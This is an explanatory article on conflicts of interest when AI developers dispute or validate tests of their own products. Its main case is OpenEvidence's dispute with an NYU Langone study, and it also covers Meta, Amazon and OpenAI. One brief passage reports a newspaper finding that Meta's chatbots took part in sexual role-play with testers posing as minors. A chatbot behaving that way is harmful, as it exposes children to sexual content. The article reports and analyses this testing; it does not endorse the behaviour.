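# Conflicts of interest when AI developers dispute or validate tests of their own products

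## What is a conflict of interest in the testing of AI products?

A person or organization has a conflict of interest in the testing of an AI product when money, career, rivalry or ideology could sway their judgment about the test. The developer, the company that makes or sells the product, has the most obvious conflict, because a good score attracts customers and investors, and a bad score published by somebody else can drive them away. Yet developers run many of the tests of their own products and often decide who else can run one. The evaluator, meaning whoever designs, runs or scores a test, can also have a conflict. For example, it may sell a rival product or depend on the developer for money or access.

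A hospital that tries out a medical chatbot for an afternoon cannot tell how often the chatbot gets a drug dose wrong, so the hospital has to rely on test results and on the people who produce them.

### The parts of a test

To measure the accuracy of a chatbot that answers doctors' questions, an evaluator first needs tasks, such as 200 clinical questions with agreed answers. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems, is called a benchmark. She then needs the chatbot itself, with its exact version, settings, tools and safeguards specified. A grader marks the answers. The grader can be a physician, a simple program, or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. The marks add up to a score, perhaps 160 out of 200. Finally, somebody uses the score to make a claim, such as that the chatbot is more accurate than its competitors or safe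 to use on a ward.

An interested party can influence every part of a test. It can pick questions that suit its product, or let the questions leak into the product's training data, which is known as contamination. It can give its own product a web search tool and leave the rival on default settings. It can choose a grader that favors its product's style of answer, report only the best of five runs, or present a result about exam questions as if it applied to patients.

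Much of this room for choice exists even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that differences in set-up and in access to the model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps, has an especially large effect. The Decoder adds in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* that even for GPQA-Diamond, an established test of science questions, different software packages word the prompts differently and use different randomness settings.

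A developer can get these details wrong as easily as anyone else. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. They traced the gap to their own computing cluster, which stopped any task as soon as it exceeded its allotted resources. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the problem.

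### A risk, not a proven fault

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers take money from the companies whose drugs they prescribe and study. Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on his work in the chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* of its 2009 report.

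The committee's definition has three elements. The primary interest is the purpose that professional judgment should serve, such as patients' welfare or sound research. In testing an AI product, that purpose is to find out how well the product works. The secondary interest is anything that might pull judgment away from that purpose, such as money, promotion, recognition, or a favour to a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure. The third element is the conflict itself, a set of circumstances that raises the risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgment. The conflict exists even if nobody's judgment is affected. A developer can therefore have a conflict of interest whether or not its claims are true.

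People accused of a conflict often reply that others should judge their results, not their finances. The committee answered that many of those who depend on a professional's decision cannot judge it, and that others may be able to judge it only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls, where it matters a lot whether one can trust the person making them. The reply is even weaker when a developer withholds the test questions or the raw answers, because outsiders then have little to judge.

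Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The committee's criteria include the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the person's discretion, the potential harm, and the person's accountability to others. Discretion matters a great deal in AI testing. A developer has a severe conflict if it writes its own questions, grades the answers with its own model and publishes only the total score. If it runs a public benchmark with public code, its financial stake is just as large, but it has far less discretion over the result.

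The medical definition of a conflict of interest seems to apply to a company that publishes a score as evidence, because the company is asking strangers to rely on its judgment as a tester. The fit is imperfect, though. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin points out in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the concept had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long ago. In law, it typically starts from a duty, like the one a trustee owes to a beneficiary, and a software company owes no such duty to everyone who reads its benchmark tables.

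Fraud, error and bias are distinct from a conflict of interest and from one another. Suppose an employee of the chatbot's developer reviews the 200 questions to remove ambiguous ones. If she discards sound questions because the chatbot got them wrong, she commits fraud. If she accidentally deletes the wrong rows of a spreadsheet, that is an error, which could raise or lower the score. Bias is a consistent tendency in one direction, and it does not require dishonesty.

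Suppose one question in ten is ambiguous, both among those the chatbot got right and among those it got wrong, and she rereads only the 40 it got wrong. She finds four ambiguous questions and removes them, which raises the score from 160 out of 200 (80%) to 160 out of 196 (81.6%). Had she reread every question, she would also have removed 16 that the chatbot got right, and the score would have stayed at 80% (144 out of 180). Each removal was justified, but the new score is still too high. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people who have it do not know that it has changed their behaviour.

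### Who tests, and who checks the test

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, sorts evaluations by the evaluator's tie to the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own product. In second-party evaluation, the developer hires a contractor to test it. In third-party evaluation, the evaluator has no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. According to the report, the advantages of third-party evaluation are that thousands of people are willing to probe these systems, that they bring a diversity of backgrounds company teams lack, and that they are independent.

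Second-party testing is the easiest to misread, because the results carry an outsider's name but the developer is the outsider's customer. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether a developer paid an external evaluator and whether it limited what the evaluator could disclose. There is no settled standard for how much independence is enough for safety claims about the most advanced models.

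No matter who runs a test, someone has to validate it by checking that the result supports the claim drawn from it. A developer has a conflict of interest when it validates its own result. It also has one when it disputes whether someone else's result supports the claim, as OpenEvidence, the maker of a medical chatbot, did when a study ranked its product below general-purpose ones. The developer's commercial interest makes it too easy on a good result and too hard on a bad one.

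Calibration is the narrower job of checking a test, a grader or a threshold against cases whose right answer is known, and adjusting it accordingly. If a kitchen scale reads 1,050 grams for a one-kilogram weight, it reads heavy and needs adjusting. The corrected scale will give the weight of a bag of flour, but a claim that the flour is fresh would need some other kind of validation.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, calibrated an AI judge in a similar way. Experts labelled a set of AI answers about the news, and engineers then adjusted the judge, without changing the grading standards, until its grades came close to the experts' labels. When grading whether answers were neutral, the judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The experts serve as the one-kilogram weight, so whoever chooses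 them has a good deal of influence over every grade the judge later gives.

### Motivated scepticism

People tend to examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, which psychologists call motivated scepticism. Mahoney (1977) found this tendency among scientists in an experiment reported in *Publication Prejudices*. He asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal to referee a short paper about whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it. Most behaviourists maintained that it does not.

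The paper was fabricated, and every reviewer got the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that favoured the behaviourist view. Another saw the same graph with the labels of two curves swapped, so that the results went against it. Three further groups saw mixed results or none. Sixty-seven reviewers sent back reports. On a scale from 0 to 6, the first two groups rated the topic's relevance nearly the same, at 5.2 and 4.9, but they rated the identical methods 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were not.

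The most telling result came from a typing mistake in the methods section, which described dividing eight children into groups of three, an impossibility. Three of the twelve reviewers who liked the results (25%) noticed the mistake, compared with ten of the fourteen who disliked them (71.4%). The groups were small, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. Still, the reviewers were experienced and had no financial stake in the outcome.

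The pattern extends beyond behaviourists. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, on whether people judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits their politics. Across the experiments, liberals and conservatives showed similar levels of bias.

The critics Baron and Jost raised a serious objection to reading such experiments as evidence of bias. As *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) reports, they argued that the studies measure rational updating instead. If someone already has good evidence for a view, a result that contradicts it is more likely to come from a faulty study and deserves closer scrutiny. A developer with years of sound internal data could say the same about a surprising bad score. That is a fair reason to check the bad score closely, but it doesn't justify accepting a good score unchecked, because a flaw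 in a test's method is still a flaw when the results are favourable.

### Why an interested critic can be right

Mahoney's hostile reviewers were harsher, but they were better at finding a real mistake. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this benefit of motivated scepticism directly in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). A questionnaire sorted 44 students into those with high and low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then had to test a claim that everyone of one type in a certain study had died early. Each of four cards stood for one person, with their type on one side and whether they died early or late on the other. The students could see one side of each card and had to choose two to turn over.

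The right cards to check are those for the person of the type in question and the person who died late, because only someone of that type who died late can break the rule. Most people overlook the second card. When the claim threatened their own type, 46% of students chose correctly, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type. A second experiment, with 80 students, used ethnic or gender stereotypes instead of early death. Of those facing an unflattering claim about their own group, 52% solved the problem, compared with 16% of everyone else.

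Dawson and colleagues explain the gap by the question people silently ask themselves. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they welcome, and nearly always find some supporting evidence, but they ask "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one, so they look for an exception. The students looked in the right place because they wanted the claim to be false, not because they had become better at logic.

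A developer has this motive and usually a lot of private knowledge that often nobody else can have. It may know that the evaluator tested an outdated version, that a safeguard was switched off, or that half the requests timed out on its servers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a policy of "trust but verify" partly because developers have distinctive insight into their technology. They also think that outsiders should be able to check developers' claims, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology or its risks. For example, a company can know more than anyone else about the flaws in a test's set-up but rather little about what happens when a tired doctor misreads the answer.

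### The evaluator's own interests

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. The clearest case is an evaluator that sells or is building a competing product. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that "companies cannot credibly grade their own homework" and that the world needs independent evaluation calibrated by experts. Most of them work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations. The argument may well be correct, but Forum AI stands to gain if people accept it.

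Funding can bias an evaluator for or against a developer. A contractor who wants the developer's next contract has a reason to write a mild report, while a research group whose donors worry about dangerous AI may feel some pressure to find danger. Access can have a similar effect. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers who need a company's computers or models for their work have a reason to avoid results that could get them cut off. Nobody has to threaten them, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model before its release can see that a scathing report might lose her that chance.

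The wish for recognition can also create a conflict of interest. The Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* observes that non-financial conflicts of this kind are found throughout academic research. Positive findings are also easier to publish than findings of no difference. In a trial summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main result was a positive finding or no difference. About 97% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other. Academics who compare two chatbots have the same reason to hope they find a difference.

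Ideology is the hardest of these interests for outsiders to see because funding statements don't disclose it. Some evaluators believe that AI companies are reckless, and others believe that critics are holding back a technology that will save lives. When an evaluator grades 200 of a product's answers, either belief can affect which ones they check again.

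## How did OpenEvidence answer a study that ranked it below general chatbots?

OpenEvidence's chatbot answers doctors' clinical questions and cites medical literature. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a medical centre in New York, published a study in which physicians rated the chatbot below general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest and asked the journal to retract the paper. It also approached a second group of academics, who ran a new comparison with the company's help and reported the opposite result within weeks.

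OpenEvidence had a lot at stake. Investors valued it at $12 billion, according to Palmer's article for the health news site STAT, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). It was also fighting a rival, Doximity, in court. But the researchers also had interests at stake, and some of the company's objections were sound.

### The NYU Langone study

In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted a first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The study compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a competing product from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, with three general-purpose models. It used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built with physicians.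 GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the answers.

The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, with newer general-purpose models and a third test. This test used 100 questions that NYU Langone clinicians had asked the hospital's secure version of GPT at work. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which product each answer came from. Three physicians rated each answer. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary above search results, as a baseline.

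The general-purpose models came out ahead on all three tests. On MedQA, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The physicians' average scores on the real queries, which the journal published in a *Peer Review File* with the referees' reports and the authors' replies, were closer together:

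| Product | Average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of their paired scores were within one point of each other. No product produced significantly more harmful or made-up content than the others.

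OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the authors concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". That conclusion seems a little generous given their later analysis. When a referee asked what kinds of mistakes the products made, the authors sorted raters' notes on low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence drew 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganized answers, but it also drew 12 of the 33 complaints that an answer omitted something critical to safety, more than any other product. These counts are only a rough guide, because the notes were optional and the authors devised the categories afterwards.

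### What the referees objected to

The study's first version had no physician ratings, and one referee thought its flaws were fundamental. OpenAI had made the benchmark (HealthBench), the model that graded the answers, and the model that came first (GPT-5). The referee called this "epistemic circularity". OpenAI trains its models towards a certain idea of a good answer, and the same idea probably influenced the benchmark's scoring rules and which answers the grader scored highly. GPT-5 could therefore have gained points by resembling its grader, even if the questions weren't in its training data.

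The authors responded by adding the real queries and the physicians' ratings. They also replaced the single grader with a panel of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, deciding by majority vote. GPT's lead over OpenEvidence on HealthBench still grew from 22.7 points in the first version to 25.4 in the second, which tested a newer GPT. But the three judges were also the three general-purpose models under test, so any bias they shared could still put the clinical tools at a disadvantage. The referee considered the panel an improvement but still asked the authors to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence. They agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary.

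The same referee objected to how the researchers had questioned the products. The researchers sent questions to the general-purpose models through an API, which lets one program send requests directly to another and gives the researcher control over the settings. They typed the questions for OpenEvidence and UpToDate into the companies' websites by hand. A website can add hidden instructions or cut an answer short, so a low score might reflect the website rather than the model behind it.

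The authors replied that they had no choice, because the clinical tools offered no API. The referee then suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The authors refused, saying that length and layout are part of what a doctor gets from a product. That is a good reply if the question is which product serves a doctor better. It is less convincing as support for their broader suggestion that the scale of general-purpose models may matter more than medical specialization, because the study cannot separate the effect of a company's model from that of its website.

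On MedQA and HealthBench, the published study also compares general-purpose models with clinical tools that were tested months earlier. The authors told the referee that they had collected the clinical tools' answers to these two public benchmarks between September and November 2025. They tested all three general-purpose models in February 2026, after upgrading each one, and returned to the clinical tools only for the real queries. The MedQA scores of OpenEvidence and UpToDate are therefore identical in the two versions of the paper. The comparison on real queries does not have this problem.

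The authors never measured contamination in the two public benchmarks, although the referee had asked them to. They acknowledged the risk and relied on the real queries, which had never been public.

### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence's public criticism centred on contamination. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose makers had chosen to leave those answers out of its training data. The company also posted what it presented as proof that other chatbots had seen common benchmark questions and their answers, as Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering*. The concern is reasonable, and the referees had raised it first. But nobody has shown how many points contamination added to the other models' scores, and it cannot explain the result on the real queries.

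OpenEvidence also complained that HealthBench rewards style, citing an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, made a similar point about AI judges, saying they "tend to reward family resemblance". (The academics behind the counter-study later found that one of their own AI judges favoured its own answers.) Style can sway human raters too. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved in the study, told Spichak for *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) that an overall ranking by physicians would favour the general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. She still thought the comparison on real queries was among the most compelling parts of the study.

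The company complained that the authors had added those queries only after the referees objected, and had not been open about how they chose them. The timing is accurate but does little to discredit the study, since referees are supposed to ask for better evidence. The lack of openness is a more serious problem. The authors wrote that they had sampled 100 anonymous queries, and they published their scoring rubric and some examples, but they did not release the full set. UpToDate called the sample "non-reproducible" and criticized the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. Both companies have an interest in making these criticisms, but they are right that outsiders cannot check whether the 100 queries were typical, or have other doctors rate the answers again.

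The two companies drew very different conclusions from these flaws. Bonis said the authors had claimed more than their investigation could support. OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology, and Nadler told Spichak by email that academics had lost their posts over "far lesser cases of academic malpractice". Nothing in the referees' reports supports an accusation of malpractice. By the end of the second round of review, one referee was satisfied and the other had asked only for clarifications and some added discussion.

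### The charge of a hidden conflict

OpenEvidence also questioned the authors' motives, claiming on X that they had asked for access to its API to power a competing medical AI of their own. The company said that when it declined, "this paper coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal required. He declined to comment further.

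The order of events is only partly known. The authors began collecting OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and submitted the paper on 1 December, more than six months before it appeared. Neither Palmer nor Spichak gives a date for the API request. If OpenEvidence refused the request after September 2025, the refusal cannot have prompted the study. An earlier refusal would fit the company's story, but it would not show that resentment prompted the study.

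The charge has some basis in the team's other work. The first version of the paper cites two medical AI models that members of the team had helped to build, MedMobile and CNS-Obsidian, though these are not necessarily competitors to OpenEvidence. If the researchers did ask for the API to build a rival product, readers should have known about it, regardless of when the researchers asked.

The paper's first version also disclosed a more direct interest, Oermann's past consulting work for Google, whose Gemini model later came first in the physicians' ratings. He also held equity in three other companies. The physicians did not know which answers were Gemini's, which limits how much such an interest could have affected their scores. It could still have affected the choice of questions or the design of the test, and that is harder to rule out because the queries have not been released.

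Spichak, whose article appeared on 31 July 2026, reports the company's letter to *Nature Medicine* but no action by the journal in response.

### The counter-study

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would be interested in a new comparison, according to Palmer. The group posted its results less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

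The study used questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence's own platform between 7 and 14 June, 100 from each of 36 specialties. An AI model lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. Between 16 and 21 June, the company emailed 12,000 US physicians, some with OpenEvidence accounts and some without. Of these, 214 responded and 149 (1.2% of those contacted) completed the evaluation. In total, 620 of the questions received at least one rating.

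Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with answers from two of the four products side by side in identical formatting. They judged which answer was better, or whether the two were about equal, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. The main measure is the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a product won minus the percentage it lost. A product that wins 42 of 100 comparisons, loses 17 and ties the rest has a win difference of 25 points.

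On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT. OpenEvidence also led on the four other measures, by its widest margin (+38.8) on source quality. The physicians in this main analysis saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge source quality from the text alone.

Feng and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for OpenEvidence's lead. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, but OpenEvidence still had a positive accuracy score (+17.2) when its answer was the shorter one. Physicians without OpenEvidence accounts also preferred it on accuracy (+22.6), though by less than those with accounts (+33.8). Familiarity with the product probably helped, but it cannot account for the whole lead.

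OpenEvidence helped write the study's plan for collecting data, collected the data and paid the physicians. The study's authors had no affiliation with the company and fixed their statistical plan in advance. Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed the data without knowing which product was which. Feng and colleagues disclosed all of this in the paper.

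Blinding the analyst protects a study against an analyst who hopes for a particular result, but not against problems that arise earlier, when somebody draws the questions, invites the physicians and generates the answers. For instance, OpenEvidence's API had no version number, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that the study tested the same product that doctors use. There is no evidence that the company interfered at any of these stages. But the work moved very fast. According to the dates that Palmer and the authors give, the company first emailed physicians about a day after it first approached the researchers.

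### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups made different choices at almost every step:

| | NYU Langone study (real queries) | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 queries that clinicians had put to the hospital's own version of GPT | 620 queries that doctors had put to OpenEvidence |
| Recruitment and payment of raters | 12 US physicians, all from one institution according to Feng and colleagues; the *Peer Review File* does not mention payment | 149 US physicians in 36 states, whom OpenEvidence recruited by email and paid |
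| Grading | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4, on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Two answers side by side, on accuracy, utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness; raters matched to their specialty |
| Access | API for general-purpose models, websites for clinical tools | API for every product |
| Data released | Scoring rubric and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings, plus the analysis code |

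Each group took its real-world questions from people already using one side's product. That matters because doctors send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A sample of his queries to one tool would contain few of the kind he sends to the other. Developers can also tune a product to the questions its users ask. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, while those in the counter-study were far longer.

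The choice of questions cannot fully explain the different results, because both groups also used HealthBench. On 187 HealthBench questions, Feng and colleagues found that physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence had trailed GPT by about 25 points on questions from the same benchmark. The NYU team had AI judges apply a fixed rubric to answers that OpenEvidence's website had given the previous autumn, while Feng and colleagues had specialists compare whole answers and used a June 2026 version of OpenEvidence. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking, and because there were several at once, it is impossible to tell how much each one mattered.

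The two studies also used measures that suited different products. The NYU physicians scored clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst, and the authors acknowledged that they had not assessed the quality of citations. The counter-study covered sources and ease of verification, which are natural strengths for a product built around citations, but not clarity.

The counter-study had more physicians, matched them to their specialties, gave every product the same kind of access and released its data. The NYU study's advantage was that its researchers had no help from the companies whose products they ranked. Neither result gives a hospital much reason to believe that one type of product is better for every clinical question. A joint study on questions that both sides accepted in advance could be more informative than either.

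### Exam scores and the word "independent"

OpenEvidence had earlier put more trust in exam questions. In a press release of 15 August 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that its model was the first AI to score "a perfect 100%" on the US Medical Licensing Examination. The test was an official sample exam that had been online for years, and the company left out all questions with images. On one question, the model disagreed with the official answer. OpenEvidence counted the model's answer as correct because seven psychiatrists it consulted agreed with the model and a drug label supported them.

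The official answer may well have been wrong. But the company describes no similar review of the questions where its model and the answer key agreed, so its checking was one-sided. The sample exam was also public, so it was open to the same contamination concern that OpenEvidence later raised against the NYU researchers. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the model had done badly on it.

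The company's later publicity emphasized that a favorable study was independent. In a press release of 20 July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians preferred its chatbot "in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI". This study was NOHARM, a test by a research network called ARISE of how often AI advice could harm patients. The release does not mention the counter-study, though readers who had followed the dispute might confuse the two. In one part of NOHARM, physicians who could use any tool used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses, compared with 19.8% for all other outside AI tools combined.

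NOHARM can fairly be called "independent", since its researchers wrote their test around real consultations that doctors had sent to specialists. Clinical tools in general also did well on it. Palmer reports that the four tested through APIs made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. But OpenEvidence chose to advertise a result about popularity, not safety. Its rival Doximity had come first on the safety benchmark, by a margin too small to be statistically significant, and OpenEvidence's press release advised readers to take the benchmark results "with a grain of salt". Nadler also disputed Doximity's score, telling Fortune (2026) that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests.

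By September the company was advertising benchmark scores again. Bruce's *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) reports its announcement that a new model, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA. The company had called MedQA contaminated in June. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* relays the company's description of the benchmark as "fully-independent". The questions are independent, since OpenEvidence did not create MedQA, but the company ran the test itself.

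According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company itself cautioned that such benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to support their own judgment. It added that the counter-study had set the right standard. The caution was warranted because Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, a difference of about two questions.

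## How can an outsider tell whether a developer's objection is sound?

An objection to a test usually implies a prediction. If contamination raised the general-purpose models' scores in the NYU Langone study, as OpenEvidence said, those models should do worse on questions they cannot have seen. If an evaluator used the wrong settings, the right ones should give a different score. An outsider can often check such predictions without knowing the developer's motives.

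The flaw also has to be big enough to change the test's conclusion. Nearly every test has flaws, so finding a real one does not by itself show that the developer's product deserved a better score.

### Six common objections

Most objections to tests of AI products fall into one of six types, and each calls for a different check.

| Objection | Check | Who has what the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic use | Compare the test with a sample of real use, then repeat it with realistic inputs | Mainly the developer, which has the usage logs |
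| Wrong configuration | Repeat the same items on the version and settings that customers had at the time | The developer, unless old versions stay available |
| Contamination | Write new questions of similar difficulty and see how far each product's score falls | Anyone with access to the products |
| Faulty grading | Have experts regrade a random sample without knowing the product or the first grade, including answers marked correct | Whoever holds the answers |
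| Too few cases | Count the separate cases, then recalculate the result with each one left out | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes results case by case |
| Withheld data | Ask for the questions, answers and grades, or have a neutral party inspect them | Whoever is withholding them |

In April 2025, Meta objected that the Wall Street Journal's testing of its chatbots was unrealistic. The Journal had reported that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with testers who posed as minors. A Meta spokesman called the testing "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company also estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

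The newspaper had tested whether the safeguards could fail, and a few transcripts are enough to show that they could. Meta's figure of 0.02% is for how often they fail in ordinary use. That matters too, but it still amounts to 200 responses in every million. Outsiders could not check the estimate without knowing how many responses it covered, how Meta recognized sexual content and how it knew which users were under 18.

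In January 2019, Amazon disputed a finding by the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini that its Rekognition software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in about 31% of photographs. Amazon said they had used an outdated version, and that its own test of the current one had produced no false matches. But Amazon had tested whether the software could match a face to others in a database, while the researchers had tested whether it could tell a person's gender. The newer version may well have been better at telling gender, but Amazon's test did not measure that.

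Unlike most objections, a complaint about withheld data can be entirely fair even if the result is correct. It gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on the result, but not to believe the opposite. The same applies to an unpublished test that a developer uses to answer a published one.

### What the ChatGPT Health study measured

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported as its main finding that the product under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed.

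The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, and 960 responses in all.

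The chatbot had to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The researchers told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers.

For only four of the 60 vignettes was D the single correct answer. They came from two scenarios, a 36-year-old whose asthma attack persisted after four uses of an inhaler, and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Four vignettes in 16 variants make 64 responses. In 33 of them ChatGPT Health chose C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, and 33 out of 64 is 51.6%. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks the failures down by scenario:

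| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The researchers added the last row later, to see whether the product also missed textbook emergencies, and it is not part of the 51.6%.

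The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way if the 64 responses were independent, but the 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness, so the real uncertainty is much larger. The under-triage rate falls to 15.6% without the asthma scenario and rises to 87.5% without the diabetes scenario. Pooling all six emergencies gives 17.2%. None of these numbers is the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the scenarios were not a random sample of the emergencies people describe to chatbots.

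The paper discloses that there were two scenarios and that asthma accounted for 84.8% of the failures. Before publication, a referee questioned whether four vignettes could support the study's major claim, and later observed that the product had not really faced 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affected its answers. Ramaswamy conceded in reply that the sample was small but argued that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients.

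The public heard less about the sample. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentioned 60 scenarios and 960 interactions and said that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care. It also said that the tool handled textbook emergencies well, but it didn't mention that the "more than half" figure was based on two illnesses.

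### OpenAI's reply

A member of OpenAI's health team replied on X, in a post that Kucharski quotes, that the failures came from only two scenarios, with roughly 85% from one of them, and that the researchers had explicitly prevented the model from asking follow-up questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product was built for conversations in which patients can add context, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. According to Pulse, OpenAI also said that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model.

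OpenAI had also re-run the evaluation on the researchers' released data, this time letting the model answer naturally and ask questions. It reported "much better performance", because the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

That figure measures how often the chatbot asked questions, not what it would have advised once the patient answered or what it told the patient to do in the meantime. Asking an asthma patient whether he can still speak in full sentences is useful if the chatbot then sends him to hospital, but in several of the original failures ChatGPT Health already had the answer and treated it as reassuring. In up to a fifth of the concerning cases, the chatbot did not ask for context.

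The figure also covers only cases counted as failures in the first test. Changing the format might have introduced errors among the answers that were originally right, such as the 27 correct responses on diabetic ketoacidosis, and the figure would not include those errors.

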